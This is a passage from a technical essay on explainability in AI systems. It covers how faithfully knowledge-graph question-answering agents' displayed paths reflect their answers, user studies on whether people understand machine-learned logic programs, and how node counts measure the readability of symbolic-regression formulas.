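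Even in this design, the displayed explanation can omit facts that decided the result. In *OntoKG-EQ*, Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) audited a system that runs fixed queries on stock-market data and displays the evidence for each finding. For 2 of 21 findings, the displayed evidence lacked trading-volume figures that the finding depended on.

Executed queries also fail easily when the graph is missing facts. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) reports that the accuracy of one such system, ChatKBQA, fell from 76.5% to 39.3% on a set of complex questions after researchers deleted 40% of the facts needed to answer them. Other designs give the language model a larger role, which makes them less sensitive to missing facts but harder to explain.

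In graph-based retrieval-augmented generation, or *GraphRAG*, a program finds the question's entities in the knowledge graph, collects facts or paths near them, and adds these to the prompt as text. The model then writes the answer. It may ignore the facts in the prompt, and there is no record of whether it used them.

An *agent* explores the graph itself. Think-on-Graph, which many later papers use as a baseline, starts from the entities in the question and lists the relations that lead away from them. The model keeps the most promising relations, usually three, follows them, and keeps the most promising entities it reaches. It then judges whether it has enough information to answer. If not, it takes another step, and if the search fails, it answers from memory. Its memory can also influence which branches it keeps and when it stops.

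### A true path with a missing step

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) uses the example question "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" An agent starts at the award and finds 97 winners. If it keeps only three, it can no longer reach directors who worked only with the other 94. Some entities also have no readable name in the graph. Adrien Brody might appear only as "m.0f4vbz", so the model cannot tell who he is and may discard him.

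Suppose the agent keeps Colin Firth and moves on to the directors he has worked with, including Tom Hooper. It still has to check which of them are American. According to Liu and colleagues, existing agents usually leave such conditions to the model's memory, and in their example the model wrongly takes Hooper for an American:

| Step | Fact | Where it comes from | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colin Firth won the Best Actor Oscar | Graph | Yes |
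| 2 | Tom Hooper worked with Colin Firth | Graph | Yes |
| 3 | Tom Hooper is American | Model's memory | No, he is British |

The path shown to the user contains only the first two facts. Someone who checks both will find them correct and may accept the answer. To spot the problem, they would have to notice that nothing in the path concerns nationality.

Steven Spielberg's path would have the same gap, but the answer would be right because he is American. The agent also dropped actors who led to other directors, and the path cannot show which directors are missing from the list as a result.

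Liu and colleagues' own method has the model choose relations instead of entities. For this question, the model builds one chain, "winner" followed by "worked with", and a second chain that requires the director's nationality to be American. A program combines the chains into a single query and runs it on the graph. All 97 actors stay in the search, and Hooper drops out because the graph lists him as British. This is close to the executed-query design, except that the model builds the query step by step and can see which relations exist. If the second chain fails, the model filters the directors from memory, and if the first chain fails, it answers the whole question from memory.

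### The Knowledge-Grounded Rate

Liu and colleagues propose the *Knowledge-Grounded Rate* to measure how often answers come from the graph. An answer scores 1 if it comes entirely from running a query or similar operation on the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplies only intermediate results and the model works out the answer partly from memory, and 0 if it comes from memory alone. The rate is the average score, expressed here as a percentage.

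They tested it on ComplexWebQuestions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the language model. About two thirds of the dataset's 3,520 test questions contain a condition like the one about nationality. I added the last column, which I calculated from the rate. No answer can score between 0 and 0.5, so a rate of 30.3 means that at least 39% of the answers scored 0.

| Method | Accuracy (F1) | Knowledge-Grounded Rate | Minimum share from memory alone |
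|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning without a graph | 35.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Think-on-Graph | 41.2 | 30.3 | 39% |
| Plan-on-Graph, a later agent | 42.2 | 37.1 | 26% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 57.8 | 69.1 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues designed both the metric and the method that scores best on it. The three possible scores match the three ways their method can finish, so a program can score it automatically. For the other agents, someone has to judge whether the model took an answer from the retrieved facts or added something from memory, which is hard to tell from outside. I would treat the exact gap in scores with caution. But their method is also clearly more accurate, a result that does not depend on the new metric, and the other agents' low rates fit the way those agents work.

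The rate also shows only which part of the system produced the answer, so a query that doesn't match the question's meaning still scores 1 if it runs and returns something.

When Liu and colleagues removed the chain that checks conditions and let the model filter the candidates from memory, the rate fell from 69.1 to 49.8, but accuracy fell only from 57.8 to 52.0. The model's memory was evidently a fairly good substitute for the graph for checking these conditions. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see a modest decline and might not realise how many explanations had lost a step.

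### When graph access improves answers

If models always answered from memory, a graph would not make them more accurate. El Khatib and Difallah compared models with and without access to Freebase, a large knowledge graph. Their system, XoG, is an agent that can also repair gaps. It uses statistics about which relations are typical for each type of entity, and embeddings that predict which entity is likely to be at the other end of a missing link. These are the percentages of ComplexWebQuestions answered correctly:

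| Model | Memory alone | 40% of needed facts deleted | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.1 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4 | 55.5 | 64.7 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8 | 68.8 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 75.9 | 80.5 |

The graph helped every model, even with 40% of the needed facts missing. With the complete graph, Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 15 percentage points, so the graph turned a wrong answer into a right one for at least that share of the questions. But the same model could answer 63% of the questions without any graph, and a user can't tell whether their question is one of those or one that needed the graph. GPT-5.5 gained only 6.5 points because it could already answer more of the questions without the graph.

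A graph with gaps can also make answers worse. On WebQSP, a set of simpler questions, Think-on-Graph with Claude Opus 4.8 answered 78.6% correctly with an incomplete graph, compared with 80.7% when the model answered from memory alone. This small decline also suggests that the graph influenced the answers, since a model that ignored the graph should have scored about the same as it did from memory.

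Repairing gaps in the graph makes a path harder to interpret, because a link may now be a statistical guess instead of a stored fact. Another agent, Generate-on-Graph, fills gaps with links from the language model's memory. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, deleted links from a graph and checked what this agent put in their place. Only 3–14% of the added links exactly matched a deleted one, yet 95–97% of correct answers did not depend on any added link that lacked support in a text. The path can therefore contain an invented link that had no effect on the answer.

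Checking the added links against written sources is of limited use, because a reader who rejected every link without a source would reject most of the true ones. Among the links that matched a deleted fact, 76–96% had no supporting passage in the text collection, since many facts in databases of this kind never appear together in one passage.

### The same question with different graphs

Pham and colleagues tested more directly whether a model follows the graph. They took 4,028 questions, each with four possible answers, and gave a model from the Qwen3.5 family five versions of the graph for each question. One of the four options was always "insufficient information". The table uses the Paris question as an example:

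| Graph | Expected answer | How often the model gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete path | Euro | 60.9% |
| Complete path plus similar entities, such as a former currency | Euro | 59.3% |
| Complete path plus highly connected entities, such as Europe | Euro | 59.9% |
| One necessary fact removed | Insufficient information | 54.6% |
| Euro replaced with French franc | French franc | 42.4% |

The irrelevant additions did little harm. But the model followed the graph much less often when the graph contained a false answer, probably because that answer contradicted what the model had memorized. This may be sensible, and a user who saw "French franc" in the path and "euro" in the answer would at least notice the conflict.

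The results with a missing fact are more worrying for explanations. The model did not choose "insufficient information" in 45% of these cases, even though the remaining facts did not support an answer. The share might be higher in normal use, because nearly all the graphs with a fact removed contained the words "Unknown entity", which may have helped the model detect the gap.

In a separate comparison, Pham and colleagues added a score to each fact for its relevance to the question. Accuracy on complete graphs rose from 63% to 69%, but the share of correct refusals on cut graphs fell from 55% to 47%. Facts that look relevant can apparently make a model more likely to answer even when a necessary fact is missing. Adding a separate check for sufficient evidence raised correct refusals to 68%, but the model also refused some questions whose answers were in the graph.

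### Removing facts and watching the answer

The experiments so far measure averages, as did the 2020 experiment that altered every edge in a recommender's graph. To find out what influenced a particular answer, researchers remove parts of the graph one at a time and rerun the model after each removal.

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) applies knowledge-graph paths to medical exam questions. The system finds the shortest path between the question's entities, turns it into a paragraph, and uses that paragraph to retrieve articles for the model. In one question, a baby's missing kidneys had caused too little amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios), which had left the baby with underdeveloped lungs (pulmonary hypoplasia). The answer options were an association, a dysplasia, a sequence and a syndrome. The path ran from pulmonary hypoplasia to oligohydramnios through persistent pulmonary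 hypertension in the newborn, for which both are risk factors.

| Removed from the path | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An association |
| Persistent pulmonary hypertension | A sequence |
| The relation "has risk factor" | A sequence |
| The whole link from persistent pulmonary hypertension to oligohydramnios | An association |

The system told the user that persistent pulmonary hypertension was the most important condition for answering the question. But nothing in the path distinguishes an association from a sequence, so the path could not have justified either answer. Doctors call this pattern the Potter sequence, so "sequence" was the correct answer, and the model gave it only when part of the path was missing. The removal test showed that the path influenced the answer, but not that it contained a reason for it. Some of the changes may also be random variation, which only repeated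 runs with the same path could rule out.

Across the exam questions, removing a whole link was most often the change with the largest effect (57 of 128 cases from one dataset and 23 of 37 from another). Removals near the start of the path changed the answer more often than removals elsewhere.

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, apply a similar test to questions about stories. They remove one entity or relation p at a time and calculate its importance:

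importance of p = 1 − similarity between the original answer and the answer without p

They then divide every score by the largest one, so the most influential item always gets 1. If a model answers almost entirely from memory and no removal changes the answer by more than 0.02, the item whose removal changes it most still gets 1. This matters because several of the tests use "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", and many models could probably answer questions about that story without a graph.

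XGRAG achieved an F1 score of 0.62 at identifying the important entities, compared with 0.54 for an older method that removes words from the retrieved text. However, the researchers had no independent record of what the model used, and they counted an item as important if it resembled the answer. For the answer "They set off to wash clothes", for instance, the entity "Clothes" counts as important. The model could have ignored that entity, so the score does not establish that the explanations are faithful.

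Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, tested the facts an agent cites. The agent visited about 12 entities per question and cited about 2. After excluding questions that the model could answer from memory, they had 25 left, and ran the agent again on altered graphs:

| Graph | Correct answers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 19 |
| Without the cited entities | 9 |
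| Without the same number of random uncited items | 21 |
| Without the entities visited but not cited | 17 |
| Only the cited entities | 17 |

The agent's answers clearly depended on the items it cited, since removing them led to ten fewer correct answers and removing random items led to no loss. It is less certain whether the citations were complete, because a difference of two questions could easily be chance. The evidence of incomplete citations is stronger for a version of the agent that had to submit them before answering. With only its cited entities available, that version went from 20 correct answers to 7, so it must have relied on much that it did not cite.

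When a system retrieves text as well as graph facts, its answers may depend mostly on the text. *PAGE-RAG* (2026) describes such a system for long documents. Its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 58.2% without text retrieval, but only to 87.9% without the explicit paths and other hints from the graph. Even on questions for which the system had chosen to use paths, removing them lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. A path shown beside one of these answers may be accurate and relevant but have contributed very little to it.

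Researchers remove facts from a prompt to test which ones a language model's answer depends on, because the displayed path is an input to the model and not a record of what the model did with it. When a database runs a query, anyone can work out from the query which facts the answer depends on. Li and colleagues likewise say that the model's reasoning remains a "black-box" even when the retrieval is easy to follow.

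Removal tests can also miss real influences. If the graph contains two paths to the same answer, removing only one may not change the answer. And if the model used a fact from the graph but can also recall it from training, the answer will stay the same after the fact is removed.

### Errors in the graph and in linking words to it

Even a model that relies entirely on the path can give a wrong answer if the path is about the wrong entity. Before a system can search a graph, it has to match the words in the question to entities in the graph, a step called *entity linking*. If it wrongly matches "Paris" to the city in Texas, every fact it retrieves may still be true, and the path will look normal if it shows only the name.

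A wrong answer can be harder to notice when it is close to the correct one. One of Liu and colleagues' questions was which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" the athlete Nate Robinson played for. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph both failed to find the team in the graph and answered "University of Washington". The correct answer was the university's football team, which is a separate entry.

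Such errors are more likely when a language model built the graph. People wrote or checked many of the facts in older knowledge graphs, but GraphRAG systems often make a new graph from a company's documents or a book. A program splits the text into passages, a language model lists the entities and relations in each, and another step merges entities that seem to be the same. *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes one benchmark that found language models not yet good enough to generate graphs without examples, and another study that reported success with GPT-3.5. Both results are for old models, so they reveal little about current ones.

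Merging can combine too few entities or too many. LightRAG, which XGRAG is built on, merges only entities with identical names, so "Dr. Watson" and "Watson" become separate entities and the facts about him are split between them. XGRAG therefore also merges entities of the same type with similar names. Without this step, its F1 score on the Goldilocks story fell from 0.71 to 0.41. But different people can have similar names, and merging them would create paths that connect one person's employer to another person's crime. *Lightfoot* (2026) reports entity errors on a collection of documents with many near-duplicate names, and adds a check on each pair of entities before merging them.

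Automatically built graphs can contain a lot of clutter. In *PAGE-RAG*, cleaning the graph built from one long text reduced it from 4,300 entities to 1,919. Someone reading a path from the original graph would probably have been unable to tell whether two of its entities were the same.

Some systems make these errors easier to find by storing the source of each fact. In Balanos and colleagues' medical graph, every link records the article and passage it came from, so a doctor can open the article and check whether it describes pulmonary hypoplasia as a risk factor. This check can reveal a fact that the language model extracted incorrectly, but not a relevant fact that it never extracted, or a better path that the search missed because one disease had two names.

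## Whether people understand machine-learned logic programs

Even a short and accurate rule may not help the person who reads it. The most direct experiments on this question come from *inductive logic programming* (ILP), a kind of machine learning that produces a logic program instead of numerical weights. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) claims that logic programs "can be easily read by humans" because logic resembles natural language.

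### Learning a program from examples

An ILP system starts with background knowledge, usually written by people, and with examples of the relation it has to learn. Suppose the relation is "grandparent", but the system knows it only as p. The table shows its input in Prolog, the programming language used in much of this work:

| Input | Prolog | English |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts | father(jake, alice). father(jake, john). | Jake is the father of Alice and John |
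| | mother(matilda, alice). mother(matilda, john). | Matilda is their mother |
| | mother(alice, ted). father(john, harry). | Alice is Ted's mother, and John is Harry's father |
| Positive examples | p(jake, ted). p(jake, harry). p(matilda, ted). p(matilda, harry). | p holds for these four pairs |
| Negative examples | p(jake, alice). p(ted, jake). | p does not hold for these two pairs |

The system searches for a program that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. "A is p of B if A is the father of B's father" is too narrow, because it covers only the pair Jake and Harry. "A is p of B if A has a child" is too general, because it also covers the pair Jake and Alice. Some systems, such as Popper, use these failures to shorten the search. When a candidate covers a negative example, Popper discards it and every more general candidate.

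This program fits all six examples (":-" means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and capital letters can stand for anyone):

```
p(A,B)  :- p1(A,C), p1(C,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

In English, A is p of B if A is p1 of someone who is p1 of B, and A is p1 of B if A is B's mother or father. A person will recognise p1 as "parent", but no one gave the system that concept. p1 is an *invented predicate*, which the system adds to make the program shorter. Without it, the program would need four rules, one for each combination of fathers and mothers.

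ILP systems can often learn from a handful of examples, but they need suitable background knowledge. Cropper and colleagues note that experts have traditionally written this knowledge by hand, which is difficult and expensive.

### A test for ultra-strong learning

Every ILP system reaches the second of Donald Michie's three grades of machine learning because it expresses what it has learned in symbols. The third grade, ultra-strong learning, requires that people taught what the system learned perform better than people who studied only the training data. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, report that in the thirty years after Michie proposed this standard, nobody had documented an attempt to show that a system met it.

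To test for it, researchers first needed a measure of comprehension. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, defined one that works like a reading test at school, with questions about a program instead of a text. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* turns Michie's comparison into a subtraction:

explanatory effect = average score with an explanation of the learned program − average score with the examples alone

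The second term matters because people can work out a lot from examples alone. A high score after reading a program could mean that the task was easy.

### The effect of names

In Muggleton and colleagues' first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course read four programs about a family tree. The programs defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", but each relation was named p. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw q1 and q2, with two-letter codes for the people. Each student saw two programs with the invented predicate p1 and two without it. For each program, students answered seven questions, such as whether p holds between two particular people, and suggested a meaningful name for p.

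| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their average score out of 7 | Students who gave a wrong name | Their average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.7 | 46 | 5.2 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.6 | 23 | 5.0 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.8 | 18 | 5.8 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.8 | 39 | 3.1 |

The remaining students gave no name. Students who recognised the relation did better on every program, but this does not show that recognising it caused the higher scores, because working through the questions may have helped some find the name. Students who had to suggest a name before answering the questions did no better than those who suggested one afterwards.

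Muggleton and colleagues also conclude that familiar words made the programs easier to understand, though they don't report the size of this effect. The effect may depend on expertise. In a pilot with 16 computer science students who knew Prolog well, 13 answered everything correctly, and most could name the programs whether or not the words were familiar. About a third of the 16 made notes, and some of them replaced p and p1 with meaningful names in their notes before they answered.

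The invented predicate shortens "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three, but the only sign of a benefit was for that program, among students who saw unfamiliar words and named the program last. The evidence was weak (p = 0.09, so a difference at least this large would arise about 9% of the time if the predicate made no difference).

Length was also a poor guide to difficulty. "Ancestor" has only four rules, but it is *recursive*, meaning its definition of p uses p itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). Students scored lowest on it, even though it came last, after they had practised on three similar programs.

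The layout of rules can matter too. Muggleton and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues in which people answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the other formats tested. In a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people described a class three times as accurately from a set of independent rules as from an ordered list in which each rule applies only if the earlier ones fail. Both studies compare ways of presenting a model, so they do not show whether reading a model is better than studying examples.

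### A rule that students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues made that comparison in their second experiment. They disguised the grandparent problem as an invented chemistry problem about which pairs of substances react exothermically (giving off heat). An ILP system called Metagol learned four rules from a few positive and negative examples. The participants were 43 students with a good background in Prolog.

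One group of 22 people saw the examples and tried to work out the rules, but only one person succeeded. The other 21 scored 1.76 out of 7 on average, and after reading Metagol's rules they scored 5.24 on a second test. Practice on the first test could explain some of that rise, but a separate group of 21 read the rules without taking the first test and scored 4.33. Subtracting 1.76 from 4.33 gives an explanatory effect of about 2.6 questions out of 7, which is much too large to be due to chance. Muggleton and colleagues describe the result as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

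However, the students probably learned less than the gap implies. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held, so guessing on those alone would have earned 2.5 points on average. A score of 1.76 suggests that many students gave up on some questions.

The questions also tested whether students could apply the rules to given facts. They could do this without knowing anything about the substances, which did not exist. A program can therefore be comprehensible in Michie's sense even if its symbols refer to nothing.

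### When an explanation lowers performance

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* describes a test of explanations for a strategy game. The researchers first used noughts and crosses, with university students, school pupils and people recruited online, and found no consistent effect. Because many of the adults already played well, the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players win by taking all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses.

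An ILP system learned rules for positions that the first player can win in one, two or three moves. The rules use the idea of a *pair*, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. All participants learned what a pair is. They then chose moves in 15 positions, trained on 9 more with feedback, and finally chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, one group also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on the rules. The main analysis compares two groups of 29 people recruited online, all with middling scores on the first test:

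| Position | What the learned rule recommends | Result of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make a move that wins | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Make a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none | Better than the group without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make a move that gives you exactly one pair and lets you use the two-move rule after your opponent blocks it | Performance fell (p = 0.005) |

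The two-move rule works because the opponent can block only one of the two pairs. The three-move rule is also correct, but people who received an explanation of it got worse at the positions it covers.

The researchers also asked some participants to describe their strategies. They collected 86 descriptions for three-move positions, from people with and without explanations, and none included all the rule's ideas in the right order. People given the explanation had probably learned only part of it, and knowing part of this rule may be worse than not knowing it at all. Someone who remembers only "make exactly one pair" will often choose a pair that doesn't lead to a win.

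### The cognitive window

To explain these results, the researchers propose a *cognitive window*. It resembles Michie's earlier "human window", which contains programs that need neither too much memory nor too much computation for a person. For noughts and crosses, a list of the best move in every position would need too much memory, and checking every possible continuation would need too much computation. A useful rule needs less memory than the list and less computation than the full check.

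The first bound of the cognitive window concerns how complicated a program people can learn. It uses the number of programs that someone might have to consider:

number of possible programs = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of rules in the program, m is the number of templates a rule can follow, p is the number of available predicates, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game, m is 4 and both p and j are 2, so each rule can take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms. There are 1,024 possible programs with two rules, about a million with four, and 34 billion with seven. The hypothesis predicts that explaining a learned program to a group of people will harm their performance if the number of possible programs of that size is higher than they can handle.

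The second bound concerns the effort of using the program, which the researchers estimate by counting the symbols a person would have to keep track of. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each square. Asking for a legal move from that board adds two more, for a total of 12. The answer contains both the old board and the new one, which adds 21, and confirming it adds 1, so finding a single legal move takes 34 symbols. An explanation cannot help if using its rule takes at least as much effort as solving the problem with the fewest basic concepts.

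The two-move program is inside the window. It has two rules, so it is one of 1,024 possible programs, a number the researchers think people from a general background can manage. It also saves effort, because a player can count pairs instead of imagining each reply by the opponent and checking whether a win is still possible.

The three-move program is outside the window because its seven rules, including the two reused from the two-move program, exceed the first bound. The researchers estimated that bound at two rules for people recruited online and four for students. The one-move program is easy to learn but fails the second bound, since "make a move that wins" saves no effort for someone already looking for a winning move.

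This account fits all three results, but the researchers set the first limit after seeing the data. They estimated it from how much of the three-move strategy participants could describe, then used it to explain why the same strategy was hard to teach. A stronger test would fix the limit in advance and predict the results for a new game. The search model is also questionable, because someone who has just read a rule does not need to find it among 34 billion alternatives. People who forget part of a long rule may have to reconstruct it, but a simple memory limit would explain that equally well.

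### Teaching one concept before another

If long programs are hard to learn, it might help to teach them in parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this with sorting. Participants arranged fruits by weight, using a balance that could compare only two at a time. In one task they merged two rows already in order, and in the other they sorted a jumbled row. An ILP system needs three rules to sort if it already has a program for merging, or five without one.

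The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 with middling scores on a reasoning test. About half learned merging before sorting, and the rest learned sorting first. In each group, some saw explanations of merging based on the learned program, such as why the lighter of two fruits goes next.

Those who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001), but they had also practised sorting more recently when they took the sorting test, which Ai and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the result. The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task, although the researchers had expected them to improve sorting. For merging, the cognitive window had predicted no benefit, because the learned program took no less effort than the simplest solution. But the result could have been the same if people had ignored the explanations, or if groups of about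 20 were too small to reveal a benefit.

Ai and colleagues see more promise in the strategies people used. They compared each person's weighings with 24 sorting algorithms. In the group that learned merging first and saw explanations, the number of people who used something like quicksort at least once rose from 7 of 20 in training to 13 in the test. Quicksort picks one item, divides the others into lighter and heavier, and sorts each part in the same way. But the test had eight sorting questions and the training only four, so people had twice as many chances to use it. As a share of all attempts, quicksort rose only from 17.5% to 23.8%. Strategies also changed in the groups without explanations.

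### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting studies, researchers had written the explanation templates by hand, which takes a lot of work for each new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this step. An ILP system learned programs for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Two language models specialised in code translated the programs into English, another model combined the translations into an explanation, and three models graded the results. Experts then chose from the highest-rated quarter, but they had to reject some explanations that ignored the circuit's structure, so a high grade did not guarantee that an explanation was correct.

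The strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to halving the list of possible faults. Suppose any one of eight gates could be broken. A test that splits them into two groups of four scores 1, the maximum, because either result eliminates half the gates. A test that separates one gate from the other seven scores about 0.54.

The analysis included 144 people recruited online. Of these, 40 learned from examples with feedback, 62 also read explanations from the language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. All then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes, and for finding a number in an ordered list. The kind of explanation made no significant difference in any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

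In a further analysis of the 56 people who did well on their first test question, those given expert explanations did better on circuits than those given language models' explanations or none. Those given the language models' explanations did no better than those given none. Ai and colleagues suggest that the experts' explanations helped because they were brief and focused on the main decision rule, whereas the language models' explanations were longer.

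This is plausible, but the supporting evidence comes from subgroups that the researchers examined after the main result. In the list task, the advantage appeared among people who spent longer reading, but in the water pipes task it appeared among quick readers, and only on difficult questions. Because the pattern differs between the tasks, it could easily be due to chance.

The grading models had rated the automated explanations above the hand-written templates from the earlier game and sorting studies, which they marked down for too little context and depth. Yet one of those templates had helped people with two-move positions. A language model's rating of an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for a test with people, at least for the models in this study. These included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may write better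 explanations, but finding out would take another experiment with people.

### When a network supplies the facts

The programs in these experiments had no more than eight rules, and their symbols were accurate. Participants saw the family tree, board or circuit exactly as the program represented it. In the game and sorting studies, researchers translated the programs into ordinary language and pictures, so the results do not show that people would understand the raw rules. The main analyses excluded the highest and lowest scorers, which makes the results harder to apply to people in general. The clearest success came in the invented chemistry study, whose participants were students who could already read Prolog.

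None of the experiments had a neural front end, so their questions could not measure how well people predict the symbols a network will produce. A person has to do this, as well as apply the rules, to predict what a hybrid system will do. Suppose a network reads family relations from old letters and gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The two relations needed to infer a grandparent would both be right in 81% of cases, and the three needed to infer a great-grandparent would all be right in 73%. Someone who understood the program perfectly would still be surprised by many of its answers.

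The few user studies of hybrid systems have mostly examined questions such as whether people agree about the texture of a leaf or notice false facts in the explanation for a film recommendation. The results suggest that people can have trouble judging whether a system's symbols are right, but these studies did not measure whether a system's rules help people predict its decisions.

An experiment could measure this by asking people to predict the decisions of the car with the stop rule from dashcam images instead of lists of symbols. Knowing the rule would probably help them if the front end worked well.

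A front end that has learned the wrong meaning for "pedestrian" is more worrying. The first Prolog experiment did not test misleading names, since its students saw either accurate familiar words or meaningless codes. A misleading name could do more harm than a code like q1, because readers would have no obvious reason to check what it stands for.

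## Readability of machine-discovered programs and formulas

Besides short logic programs, machines discover formulas, algorithms and mathematical proofs, some of which run to millions of lines. Researchers seldom test whether people understand these discoveries, and for formulas they usually count the symbols as a substitute.

This practice comes from *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* traces the method to BACON, an early system that rediscovered the forms of well-known scientific laws by looking for constant ratios, products and differences. Current systems try many combinations of variables, constants and operations and look for a low score, which in a simple version is:

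score = error + λ × size

A formula's size is usually its number of *nodes*, where each variable, constant and operation counts as one. The constant λ sets the penalty for each node. Without this penalty, the search would favour long formulas that fit random errors in the measurements.

### Two formulas for one patch of mould

Suppose a patch of mould covers 4, 8.5 and 16 square millimetres on days 2, 3 and 4. The table compares three formulas for its area on day x, with λ set to 0.1:

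| Formula | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Squared error | Nodes | Score | Forecast for day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 4 | 9 | 16 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.55 | 36 |
| 2^x | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.55 | 64 |
| 1.5x² − 3x + 4 | 4 | 8.5 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 1.10 | 40 |

The longest formula fits perfectly but scores worse than the other two because of its length. The other two have the same score, although they suggest different mechanisms. The area would grow as x² if the patch spread outward at a constant speed, and as 2^x if every part of the mould kept growing and the patch doubled each day. A measurement on day 6 could distinguish between the two formulas.

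The tie also depends on the list of operations. If the programmer includes "square" as a single operation, x² has only two nodes, which breaks the tie in its favour without adding any information about mould.

### What a node count measures

*GESR* (2026), which presents a new search method, is typical of current practice. It states that overly complex expressions are hard to interpret, so it compares methods by the average number of nodes in their formulas.

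A formula's node count doesn't reflect how its parts fit together. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023), a report on a competition, points out that f(g(h(x))) has 4 nodes and f(x) + h(x) × g(x) has 8, although the longer one is simpler. For example, the two formulas could be sin(exp(√x)) and sin(x) + √x × exp(x). You can picture the longer formula by drawing its parts separately, but you have to work out the shorter one from the inside.

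Other scores are meant to correct for this. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes one that combines the complexity of each operation with that of everything inside it, so nested operations count as more complex. *Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression* (2021) tested a score based on which mathematical symbols a formula contains. Searches using this score worked best when a simple formula had generated the data, but they failed to find well-fitting models for the hardest problems. The paper still uses length to indicate how interpretable the results are, though it says length tracks interpretability only partly.

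Studies of human readers give some support to node counts as a measure of readability. In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012), participants wrote out expressions and rated how easy they were to understand. A linear model predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.96, using structure as well as size. Its inputs were total size, depth of nesting, and the number and average size of sub-expressions. However, the ratings only measure how easy the notation is to understand. Someone could find x² and 2^x equally easy to read as formulas for a mould's growth and still not know how the mould grows.

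Evidence on other kinds of model is mixed. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* cites a 2016 study that found a clear link between the complexity and interpretability of decision trees, but also a 1993 study in which some explanations were "too short" to match experts' experience. The Prolog experiments showed that a short program can also be hard to follow.

### When a network supplies the variables

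A reader of the mould formulas knows that x is the day. A hybrid system may instead search for a formula whose inputs come from a neural network, and the reader may not know what those inputs mean. The method in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) keeps known variables but allows learned curves inside the formula. This makes the formula only slightly harder to understand, because a person can plot each curve and trace every step of the calculation.

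It is much harder to interpret a formula if nobody knows what its variables are. Suppose a network turns each video of a toy car into two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and symbolic regression finds that the distance travelled is z₁ × z₂. This looks like the familiar law that distance is speed multiplied by time. But all these meanings fit the data equally well:

| z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|
| Speed | Time |
| Time | Speed |
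| Twice the speed | Half the time |
| Distance | Always 1 |

In the last row, the network has already computed the distance, and the formula only multiplies it by 1. If the search and the network can adapt to each other, the single-node formula "distance = z₁" scores best. A length penalty that applies only to the formula therefore rewards moving the law into the network, where nobody can read it.

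This problem resembles a reasoning shortcut and has a similar remedy. An engineer can measure the speed and duration in a sample of videos and compare them with z₁ and z₂. If neither number matches a known quantity, the formula may still predict well, but the engineer can't tell from it what the prediction depends on.

### Programs found by search

Language models have extended this kind of search from formulas to whole programs. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, a language model repeatedly rewrote a short function and another program scored the results. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on longer programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, has a language model modify some of the better ones, scores the new versions, and uses the best in the next round. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve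 and ShinkaEvolve followed.

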